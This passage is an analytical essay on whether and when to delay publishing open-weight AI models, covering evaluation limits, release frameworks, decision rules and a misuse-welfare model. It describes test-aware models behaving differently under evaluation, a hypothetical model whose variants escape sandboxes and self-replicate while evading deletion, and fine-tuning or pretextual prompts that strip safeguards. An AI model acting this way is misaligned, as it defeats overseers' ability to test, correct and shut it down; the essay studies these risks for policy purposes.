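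Test awareness is a more serious problem when assessing the risk of loss of control than the risk of misuse. If a model is hiding a skill, intensive training on that skill will probably reveal it. Testers can't do the same when they are measuring what a model chooses to do, because training it towards a choice changes the behaviour they want to observe. Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a model that treats its surroundings as a game may do things it would not otherwise do.

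Even a model that behaves the same way everywhere can pass a safety test by luck. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Part of the reason is statistical. If a model never escapes in *n* independent runs, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its escape rate is below about 3/*n*. Forty runs without an escape are compatible with a rate of 7%. A thousand such runs lower the limit to 0.3%, but people may run a popular model millions of times.

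Outsiders can also find abilities that the developer missed. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had published the previous September, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems. Together with a technique that made the model reason for longer, this raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 27% to about 57%. The worked solutions came from a newer Google model, so an old open model can keep improving as long as better models exist to generate its training data. Outsiders may find less in a model that has already been trained extensively in reasoning, which is one reason Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic gains from gpt-oss, but nobody can rule out a new method that would find more.

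Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only make safeguards harder to remove. Removing them is often still fairly easy. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have used fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples to defeat the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

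Filtering the training data has done better, but with mixed results. Some studies found that it greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. But when OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used for gpt-oss, the model did about as well at biology as a similar model trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works for removing a whole scientific field but not for targeting a propensity, such as refusing harmful requests.

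For loss of control, good behaviour in the released model is weak evidence about how modified versions will behave. Restraint is a tendency that further training can change, and developers are unlikely to remove the relevant abilities, such as planning and programming, because people want the model for them.

Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. Test environments are usually simpler than real networks and have fewer defenders, as in the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests. Models may also find the answers instead of solving the problem, so OpenAI had to block every website it could find with solutions to its hacking puzzles. An impossible task may provoke behaviour that is rare in normal work. And a worst-case test assumes that somebody with millions of dollars will do the same training, which is more plausible for some kinds of training than for others.

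Wallace and colleagues consider a poor score on their hacking tests stronger evidence than a good one, because a model that fails them clearly lacks some necessary skill. This is compatible with Krueger's point, which was about proof that a system is safe overall. If a model fails after serious effort to draw out one skill, that is decent evidence that it currently lacks the skill, but not that it would behave safely once it had it.

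### One imaginary model, two sets of evidence

Suppose a company has built a model called Heron and wants to publish its weights next week. Heron learned from 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and has 900 billion parameters, of which it uses 40 billion to process each token. It can work on a software project for two days without help, and a compressed version runs on eight data-centre chips.

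In the first case the evidence is strong. Testers make twenty variants by ordinary fine-tuning and give them impossible tasks, and six break out of their sandboxes. The testers also train a version for survival and run it 40 times in a realistic simulation of several cloud companies. In 12 runs it acquires machines, copies itself onto them and is still running a week after the testers start trying to delete it. Security staff using their normal tools miss half of the copies. The best existing open model, given the same training, does not survive in any run.

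The outcome would be severe, because the copies keep running and nobody can reliably remove them. It is also credible, because the tests cover the model's own steps, a great many organisations could obtain eight chips, and the security staff's failure is evidence of how defenders would perform. One gap in the evidence is that the variants that escaped and the version that survived are different models, and nobody has seen one model do both unprompted. Publication would clearly add to the risk, given how the existing model performed. The company tries the lesser measure of training Heron not to escape, but the behaviour returns after fine-tuning on 500 harmless examples.

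A delay would give the company time to attempt a deeper fix and cloud companies time to learn to recognise the copies. The evidence therefore justifies withholding the weights until the variants pass a repeat of the tests. Meanwhile, the company could host Heron and let vetted outsiders check the findings. Withholding the weights permanently would be premature, because nobody yet knows whether the fix will work.

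In the second case, Heron succeeds at about 60% of separate replication tasks but never completes the whole sequence in 40 runs. The best existing open model scores about the same on those tasks. One variant in twenty left its sandbox once, to look up an answer. In a third of the runs, Heron's written reasoning includes a statement that the run may be a test.

The imagined outcome is as severe as before, but the pathway is much less credible. The evidence includes one minor escape and no example of survival. The 40 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 7%, and Heron's remarks about tests make them even less reassuring. Publication seems to add little risk, although both models may have gone through the same flawed tests.

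In three weeks, the testers could rebuild the simulation so that Heron stops remarking on it, and run the sequence 200 more times. That justifies a three-week delay, after which the company should publish unless the new runs turn up something worse. It doesn't justify waiting six months to be safe, because nobody could say what the other five months were for.

### What existing proposals would do with it

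Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. The developer releases a green model with standard precautions. For a yellow model, it stages the release, gives access to vetted researchers, or hosts the model while evaluation continues. A red model has crossed a threshold for an unacceptable outcome, and the developer suspends its release pending re-evaluation. The developer places a model by considering its abilities, who might use or alter it, where people will run it, and how well society could absorb the harm. Heron is red if the evidence is strong. If the evidence is ambiguous, Heron is probably yellow, but two honest teams could disagree because Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and provide no scores.

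In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose leaving most models open. Above certain safety thresholds, only credentialed researchers could download the weights or work with the model in a sandbox, and some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds, so the proposal gives no definite answer for Heron, which is an ambiguous case. But its general principle is that developers should open a model only if they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks, which counts against publishing Heron.

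MAIAM, the proposal by Toh and Jain, is the strictest. It rates a system on capability, autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings decides the tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_stakes, T_safety)

Nobody may publish the weights of a top-tier system. Heron worked independently for two days, which puts it at about level 3 on Toh and Jain's autonomy scale of 0 to 4. That rating pushes it towards the top tier regardless of its escape test results. Starting further agents counts as level 4, and ordinary coding tools now do that routinely, so this rule could cover many models that have never tried to escape. A single mistaken rating would also be enough to restrict a model.

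The simplest rules use size. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and an American executive order, since rescinded, required reports above 10²⁶. A government could use such a threshold to ban publication, though neither of these did. The usual estimate of training computation is six times the active parameters times the training tokens. For Heron that gives 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. A hypothetical limit of 500 billion total parameters would cover it. Toh and Jain would use computation only to set a minimum tier, because its relationship with ability changes as algorithms improve. Training computation also doesn't account for cheap improvements made after release.

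| Rule | Heron, strong evidence | Heron, ambiguous evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three zones | Red: suspend release and re-evaluate | Probably yellow: staged or vetted access |
| Openness by demonstrated safety | Vetted downloads, a sandbox or no open tier | Unclear, leaning against publication |
| Closed top tier (MAIAM) | No public weights | Probably no public weights |
| Limit of 10²⁵ operations | No restriction | No restriction |
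| Limit of 500 billion parameters | Restriction | Restriction |
| The five questions | Delay until the variants pass a retest | Three-week delay for one experiment |

The size limits lead to the same outcome in both cases because they don't depend on the test results. The outcome under MAIAM is nearly the same in both cases because Heron's autonomy outweighs the other findings. Under the zones, the outcome depends on the evidence, but a developer would find it harder to predict.

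### Uncertain standards and irreversible releases

An AI Frontiers essay objects that legal unpredictability is itself harmful. Legislators, agencies and courts disagree about how much risk is acceptable and what counts as reasonable care. A company that hosts its model can adapt as the rules become clearer, while one that has published its weights remains exposed to liability for things it can't control. Developers may therefore keep harmless frontier models closed. The essay asks for a minimum level of confidence in the evidence before any restriction, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

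The objection is strongest against rules that rest on an overall judgement, including the zones and, to some extent, the five questions. A regulator can reduce the problem by publishing the tests, the pass mark and the deadline before testing begins. The objection is less persuasive as a reason to wait. The essay claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages, but that claim looks dated after a year in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

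Tse and colleagues reply that thresholds must be lower for open models, because a publisher that underestimates a danger cannot correct the mistake after release, whereas a host can. They don't say how much lower, and they accept that thresholds might rise if the community around open models proves good at finding threats.

The two sides partly disagree because they address different questions. Tse and colleagues focus on how much danger should trigger action, while AI Frontiers focuses on how sure anyone should be that the danger exists. One could act at a lower level of danger and still demand good evidence that a model has reached it. But because publication can't be reversed, there is less reason to insist on certainty, since conclusive evidence could arrive too late to stop the release.

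The best compromise is probably to require more evidence for more drastic restrictions, much as police need less evidence to stop someone than a court needs to imprison them. One specific, unexplained result would justify a delay of a few weeks to investigate it. An open-ended delay would require evidence for every step of the pathway, as in Heron's first case. Denying release would also require a good reason to think that no fix or later finding would change the decision.

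Before publication, only the developer and the people it gives access to the model can collect this evidence, so someone has to require the developer to look for it. AI Frontiers would accept such a requirement if necessary, and suggests that frontier developers could have to obtain outside evaluations before a release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for going ahead.

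## Weighing a mistaken restriction against a mistaken release

Tests on a model are sometimes wrong, so anyone who decides about releases will sometimes hold back a harmless model and sometimes publish a dangerous one. People who favour delay usually think that publishing a dangerous model is so much worse that a developer in doubt should wait. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can reverse a release.
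2. A developer can reverse a delay at any time, by publishing.
3. The possible loss from a release is extreme.
4. Waiting brings information about the danger, or protection against it.

Irreversibility is the most secure of these. Even AI Frontiers, in an essay against precaution, concedes that published weights may be impossible to withdraw. The effects of most releases fade as users move to newer models and defenders adapt. This is less reassuring for a loss of control, because a model that keeps itself running can continue after its users have moved on.

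The claim that a delay is reversible is weaker, since the lost months can't be recovered and the model may be too old to be much use when it is released. Climate policy raises the same problem. Money spent on climate change can't be recovered, so some people want to wait until the science improves, but the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that the warming continues in the meantime and can't be undone either.

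*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes permanent losses from both publishing and withholding weights in a mathematical model of release decisions. Its subject is misuse, but the same structure applies here. Publishing weights brings a one-time loss because nobody can recall them. Keeping them on a company's servers can bring one too, if someone breaks into the company, a government takes control of it or its service fails for everyone at once. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs. Hosting the AI model indefinitely was the best policy in about 26% of them when these losses were at the low end of their range, and in about 13% when they were at the high end. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they show that assuming delay does no harm can change which policy comes out best.

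Whether the possible loss is extreme enough to justify a delay depends on how likely it is and what the delay costs.

### Most alarms about a rare danger are false

Suppose 1 in 100 of the models that developers want to publish is dangerous, meaning its release would significantly raise the risk of a loss of control. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

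Out of 1,000 models, 10 are dangerous and the test flags 9 of them. The other 990 are safe, and the test flags 99 of those. It therefore raises 108 alarms, of which 9 are correct:

9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8.3%

So a flagged model is about eight times as likely to be dangerous as an average one, but is still probably safe. Most people find this surprising. When researchers gave physicians a similar problem about a cancer test, about 95 in 100 gave an answer near 75%, roughly ten times the correct figure.

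*Euston* (2026) gives a real example from AI, a model trained to recognise false mathematical statements. In a realistic collection, where about 1% of statements are false, only about 1.5% of those the model flagged as false would be false. The test for dangerous models in the invented example is much better.

Repeating the test helps if the repetitions are independent. Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 90/10, or nine. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 1 to 11 after one alarm. A second independent alarm raises them to 9 to 11, or 45%, and a third to 81 to 11, or 88%. However, two tests that share a flaw, such as an unrealistic simulation, can both be wrong for the same reason. Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who tries a hundred attacks on a model, choosing each one based on the last, has run only one trial. A second trial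 requires starting again with a different operator or a fresh random seed.

Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, also shows that a high detection rate is of little use by itself. If a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, an alarm raises the probability of danger only from 1% to about 1.06%. If a developer reports that a test "catches 90%" without giving the false-alarm rate, readers can't tell how much an alarm should raise their estimate of the danger.

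The least certain input is the assumption that 1 in 100 models is dangerous. If the true share is 1 in 10, a model that sets off a single alarm has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and if it is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 0.9%. The share depends on which models one counts. Hardly any of the models on Hugging Face could keep themselves running without help, so the share among all of them must be tiny. It could be much higher among the few models that can work alone for days, and the escapes of 2026 are a reason to think so.

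### When a delay pays for itself

A one-in-twelve chance may still be far too high if the loss would be enormous. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model today, *r* the share of that loss a delay would avert, and *C* the cost of the delay, which people bear whether or not the model is dangerous.

Publishing now has an expected cost of p × L. Delaying has an expected cost of p × (1 − r) × L + C, because some of the danger remains and the delay itself costs something. Delay is the better choice when

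p × L > p × (1 − r) × L + C,

which simplifies to

**p × r × L > C.**

For a flagged model, *p* is 0.083. If a delay would avert 30% of the loss, *p* × *r* is about 0.025, so the delay is worthwhile only if the loss *L* is more than about 40 times the delay's cost *C*. If the delay costs society $100 million, the loss must exceed about $4 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's 2025 framework. If the delay costs $10 million, the loss must exceed only about $400 million, which is below the SB 53 threshold.

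The table gives the number of times larger than *C* the loss must be, using the same invented test:

| Share of the loss averted | Flagged model (p = 8.3%) | Untested model (p = 1%) | Model that passed (p = 0.11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 12 | 100 | 890 |
| 30% | 40 | 330 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 120 | 1,000 | 8,900 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 10,000 | 89,000 |
| None | No loss is large enough | No loss is large enough | No loss is large enough |

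People who argue for delay tend to focus on *L* and their critics on *p*, but *r* matters just as much. *r* is near zero if a similar model is already available to the same careless operators, or if nobody uses the extra time. Even if a model were certain to cause a catastrophe, delaying its release would be pointless if the same catastrophe happened three months later.

Commey gives an example, again about misuse, in which defenders get a model one year before the public does. They need two years on average to build protection with it, while sophisticated attackers need three months on average to find a substitute. The chance that the defenders finish within the year and before the attackers is only about 11%. An unlimited head start would barely help, because the attackers would still usually find a substitute first. How much a delay slows each group is a separate problem, but the example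 shows that a year's delay can be almost worthless.

Kaur proposes a simpler rule, which compares the loss from an unsafe release with the loss from an unnecessary delay. If the loss from an unsafe release is 100 times as large, the rule favours delay once the probability of danger passes about 1%. This assumes that the delay prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only 30%, the threshold rises to about 3.3%.

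All of these quantities are hard to estimate, and *L* for a loss of control is close to guesswork. The rule still helps show what people disagree about. Someone who wants a six-month delay for a model that passed its tests must believe that the loss would be thousands of times the cost, that the tests are poor, or that the delay would do an unusual amount of good.

### The value of waiting

Delay can avert a loss in two ways. People may build protections in the meantime, or learn that the model is dangerous and decide not to publish it. Economists have studied the value of such learning since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied it to environmental decisions.

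Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the basic version. Someone can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone and decide later. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows how much the untouched land will be worth, but by the second period the owner will find out. An owner who ignores this compares the average value of developing with the average value of preserving and picks the larger. An owner who waits can see which is better and then pick. If *A* and *B* are the later benefits of the two choices, and *E* means the average over everything that might happen, then

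E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]).

The difference between the two sides is called the option value, or quasi-option value, of waiting. It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner being risk-averse.

The same reasoning applies to publishing a model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publication is worth 100 if the model is harmless and −1,000 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 8%. Publishing today is worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 = 12 on average. That is more than zero, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours publication.

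Now suppose the developer could wait three months, which would reduce the value of a harmless release from 100 to 90. If tests during those months show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer publishes only a harmless model, and the average value is 0.92 × 90 = 82.8. If the developer learns nothing and publishes the model anyway, the average value is 2.8, which is worse than publishing at once. Waiting helps only because of what the developer learns. If the tests never flag a harmless model, they only have to catch about 12% of the dangerous ones for the delay to be worthwhile.

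This is why a delay needs to include an experiment. The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Open models fit that assumption only partly, because outsiders discover many of a model's abilities only after its release, and a developer who waits may never learn about them. Giving vetted researchers the weights is a compromise, since they can make some of the same discoveries without a public release.

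Rare behaviour is hard to learn about, even with extra time. Kaur calculates how many trials without any harm would justify a release if an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay. The developer starts out thinking it equally likely that the model misbehaves at a given rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1% of trials, 915 clean trials are enough. If it is 0.01%, about 92,000 are needed. A long test of an autonomous agent may run for days on expensive hardware, so a few months of extra testing could leave the developer almost as uncertain as before. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it provided protection or led to a better test.

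Economists have rarely measured the value of waiting in practice. The OECD describes a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues of forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Forests are a distant comparison, and the value of waiting could be larger for AI models because people can learn so much from a few weeks of testing. It would still be odd to calculate an option value precisely when nobody has a decent estimate of *C*.

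### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If the possible loss has no upper limit, the break-even rule can justify delaying almost any release. Some people count all future generations, as well as everyone alive, among the losses from human extinction. Suppose that comes to 10¹⁶ lives, that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, and that delay would avert 30% of that risk. Delay would then save an expected three million lives. No plausible harm from delay would outweigh that, and the same reasoning would block the release of harmless software such as a spelling checker. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money.

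There are good reasons to reject this use of the rule. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance of such an event from a one-in-a-trillion chance, so a thousandfold difference in the answer would depend on a guess. An open model might also, with some equally tiny probability, help a researcher prevent an extinction, and then the same argument would forbid delaying it. The argument also makes testing irrelevant, because a clean result that makes danger nine times less likely would still leave an enormous expected loss.

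An essay in AI Frontiers makes a related objection. It treats risk as the product of probability, consequence and confidence in the estimates, and points out that nobody would accept restrictions on speech, groceries or electricity without specific and compelling evidence of harm. A careful estimate of *p* already reflects the quality of the evidence, so multiplying by confidence counts it twice. Requiring such evidence is still a sensible rule for governments, because officials can always imagine a catastrophe and could restrict anything without some minimum standard.

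Özcan and colleagues, who are much more willing to restrict releases, also ask that threats be credible, though they are concerned with misuse. Both sides could therefore accept a minimum standard of credibility, and a demonstrated pathway to a loss of control would be a reasonable one. However, many small risks can pass such a standard one at a time. A thousand releases that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in disaster have a combined chance of about 1%. Regulators can address this by setting a limit on the combined risk of all releases, rather than treating every model as an emergency.

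The developer of the flagged model can't use the objection to tiny probabilities, because 8% is not tiny. People insure their houses against much less likely events.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

The calculations so far assume a single developer. In reality, several companies may have models of about the same ability, and one release is enough to make that ability public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

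Their mathematical version assumes that everybody wants what is best for the world. Each of *N* people estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, which follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. The chance that at least one person acts is

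1 − 0.84ᴺ,

which is about 50% for four people, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. None of them needs to be reckless or biased. The decision simply falls to whoever made the largest error in the optimistic direction.

Open-weight releases fit this description fairly well, since one company's mistake makes the capability available to everybody. However, developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so their errors are not independent. They will often be right or wrong together, which makes the curse weaker than the formula implies. But a company that gains financially from a release is likely to lean towards thinking it safe, which makes the problem worse.

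Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. A developer could discount its own optimism, because that optimism will only be decisive if everyone else is more worried. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimate is above zero, but one of four people should wait until it is above 1. Developers could also decide jointly. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. A national law can bind all the developers in one country, but the curse reappears between countries, because the government with the most favourable view of a release will allow it.

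Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious historical objection to their own principle. Many advances came from people who ignored the majority, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that the principle might not have improved history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that mavericks may have been useful mainly because past societies were too obedient. The record of open-weight AI favours the mavericks so far, since none of the many published models has caused a loss of control. But nearly all of them were too weak to cause one, so their record is weak evidence about the next few.

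### When the most worried reviewer decides

The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one of several people can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members has a veto. Suppose five reviewers must all approve a release whose true value is +1. With the same random errors, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly block it.

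An approval process can contain a veto even if nobody calls it that. If a company needs approval from its own safety team, an outside tester and a government institute, any one of them can block a release. Toh and Jain's rule of going by the highest of four ratings works similarly, because a single high rating determines the result.

A majority vote works much better than letting any one reviewer block or approve a release. If at least three of the five reviewers must object to block the release, the chance of wrongly blocking it falls from 58% to about 3%. The improvement is smaller if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so giving them different tests and information would help. It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who decided not to acquire the ability because they thought it dangerous, as well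 as everyone else the action would affect.

The two problems can exist side by side. If one country gives five reviewers a veto and another has no review at all, the first will block many harmless models while the dangerous ones are released in the second. Adding a sixth reviewer in the first country would block more harmless models without stopping the releases in the second.

### Judging a delay before and after the fact

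If a published model causes a disaster, people will probably find out. A harmless model causes no disaster whether or not its developer publishes it, and if the developer withholds it, people don't see the real benefits they missed. A reviewer who approves a dangerous model may therefore lose their career, while one who blocks ten harmless models is likely to hear only from the developers. This pushes reviewers towards caution, while the hope of profit pushes many developers the other way.

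Measuring the false-alarm rate is hard for a related reason. Kaur explains that to find out how often a test detects a dangerous ability, a tester needs a reference model known to have it. To measure false alarms, the tester also needs models known to be safe. For loss of control, the closest substitutes are open models that have circulated for a year or two without incident. If a new test flagged ten out of fifty such models, that would suggest a false-alarm rate of about 20%. But older models are less capable, so the test might flag safe models more often at the frontier.

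When a developer eventually releases a delayed model and it does no damage, critics may call the delay a false alarm, as many have with OpenAI's GPT-2. The later release is useful evidence, but it can't show what would have happened if the model had come out earlier, because defenders have had more time to prepare and similar models may have been released in the meantime.

Delaying a model that turns out to be harmless is a false positive, but the decision may still have been reasonable, depending on what the developer knew, or could easily have found out, when making it. With the invented test, 11 out of 12 flagged models are harmless, so a developer who correctly follows the break-even rule will delay many harmless models. Looking only at those 11, or only at the harmful one, would give a misleading picture of the developer's judgement.

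This defence could excuse any restriction, so it needs limits. A delay was a mistake from the start if nobody planned to learn anything from it or if a similar model was already available. A delay that was reasonable at first becomes a mistake if it continues after the planned tests have found no problems. To make this checkable, a developer or regulator could write down its estimates of *p*, *r*, *L* and *C* before the delay begins, along with the result that would end it.

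Written estimates can also be checked over many decisions. Suppose a regulator delays a series of unrelated models and gives each an 8.3% chance of being dangerous. If the estimates are right, the first twelve will all turn out harmless about 35% of the time, so a dozen false alarms would be little evidence that the estimates are wrong. Fifty in a row would happen only about 1% of the time, and the regulator should then conclude that its estimates are too high. But the check works only if somebody eventually finds out whether the models were dangerous, which may never happen for a model that stays unpublished.

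## Whom a delay holds back when similar models exist

A delay averts harm only if it keeps a model from someone who would have caused harm with it. The delay may barely affect a government hacking unit that can steal the weights or already has a similar model, while a small company that wants to use the model to check its own software for flaws may have to wait until it is released. Commey's welfare model, which adds up the benefits and harms to society, centres on this difference. It deals with misuse, mainly hacking, so it needs changes before it applies to a loss of control.

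### Four policies and three groups

Commey imagines a company that has just trained an AI model useful to both attackers and defenders. The company chooses between four policies:

- Controlled access: the company hosts the model or gives it to vetted users, and never publishes the weights.
- A defender-first window: selected defenders get the model at once, and everybody else gets the weights after a set time.
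- Safeguarded open weights: the company publishes immediately, with safeguards such as trained refusals in place.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the company publishes immediately with hardly any safeguards.

Three groups respond to that choice. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute if they can't get the model. They might build one, steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or wait for a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries would misuse a model that was easy to get, but won't go to much trouble for it. Defenders, the many companies, public bodies and volunteer programmers who protect software, can also look for substitutes, but they often have less money and fewer ways to get them.

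Commey gives sophisticated adversaries and defenders each a rate, λ, at which they find a substitute. A rate of 0.95 a year means an average wait of 1/0.95 years, or about 12.6 months. A group's chance of success in the next month stays the same however long it has been looking, so the probability that it has not found a substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its λ is the sum of their rates.

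The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so defenders wait about 17 months on average. Commey chose both rates for illustration, and nobody has measured either.

### What a release adds for each group

Suppose the model would give a group a capability worth *q*. An immediate release provides all of it today. Under a restriction, the group might have found a substitute by time *t* anyway, so the release adds only

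**q × e^(−λt)**

to its expected capability at that time. At the baseline rates this comes to:

| Group | Rate per year | Added after 3 months | Added after 1 year | Added after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.79q | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.84q | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| A group with no substitute | about 0 | nearly q | nearly q | nearly q |

After a year, a release adds less for sophisticated adversaries than for defenders, because more of the adversaries would have found something similar by then. It adds most for people with no substitute, and Commey expects opportunistic adversaries to have almost none. A restriction therefore holds back opportunistic adversaries most, defenders less, and sophisticated adversaries least.

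That ordering can change. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, a release would add 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders after one year. The value of *q* can also differ between groups. Commey's baseline sets it at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which brings the additions after a year close together, at 0.43 for the adversaries and 0.47 for the defenders.

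For amateurs, *q* may be small at present. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards, sometimes just by claiming to protect a company. But a security consultant told Axios that much of the AI-written malware in circulation isn't very good, and that few people have the skill to use these models on a large scale. An amateur who downloads a model gets the weights immediately but still has to learn that skill.

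Commey also adds up how much access time each group gets in total, counting later years for less. With a discount rate ρ, a group that looks for a substitute under a restriction can expect

**λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))**

discounted years of access. The baseline ρ is 0.35, so access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. That gives sophisticated adversaries 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, against 2.86 for each if the company had published at once. A restriction leaves adversaries with more access time than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster.

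The restriction may still be justified, since adversaries lose 0.77 years. In a simplified version, where harm rises in proportion to capability, permanent restriction still allows a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with published weights, which is 73% at the baseline. If that harm would have been 100 units, the restriction averts 27, and release is better only if its other effects are worth more than 27. Those effects include better defence and wider access, minus opportunistic misuse and any irreversible loss. If adversaries found substitutes in three months on average, the restriction would avert only 8 units. But if the other effects of release are harmful on balance, release is never better, however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

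### Early access for defenders

A defender-first window is meant to give defenders a head start. In Commey's model they get one only if they finish deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

**μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),**

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no deadline. The second is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

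At the baseline, defenders need just under five months on average (μ = 2.5), and a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. The 11% chance in the earlier example comes from much slower defenders (μ = 0.5) and much faster adversaries (λ = 4). With those rates, the first part of the formula limits the chance of success to one in nine, however long the window lasts.

Chinese developers' recent delays have been far shorter than a year. In August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. Z.ai could learn something from tests in that time, but a two-week delay meant to let defenders prepare would succeed only about 9% of the time at Commey's baseline rates.

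Even the baseline may be too optimistic about defenders. A software fix doesn't protect users until they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public, but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

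People disagree about how well defenders can keep up. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right about different defenders, so it matters who gets early access. Commey suggests tying the early-access window to milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not protect themselves alone, rather than to a date.

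### Which policy comes out best

When Commey combines the baseline numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.07, followed by safeguarded open weights (−1.11), controlled access (−1.46) and minimally restricted weights (−1.96). The units have no real-world meaning. Commey allowed windows of up to two years and warns against reading 1.72 as a recommendation because it is so close to that limit.

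Commey varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights were the best policy in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares change considerably with the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, nearly as often as safeguarded open weights with those wider ranges (33.4%).

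The result depends especially on the amount of opportunistic misuse. Controlled access wins only 2.5% of the time in the quarter of combinations with the least misuse, but 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The speed of sophisticated adversaries matters less, with controlled access winning 25.3% of the time when they are slowest and 12.9% when they are fastest. The case for restriction may therefore depend more on people who would otherwise have no similar model than on a foreign intelligence service that would soon have one anyway.

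Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group needs to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm would come from people who act only when a model is easy to get. Someone could make any of the four policies come out best by choosing these inputs to suit it. The framework is more useful for finding which input two people disagree about than for choosing a policy.

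### Careless operators instead of hackers

Commey does not extend the framework to loss of control. In the extension below, all numbers are invented except those from the baseline.

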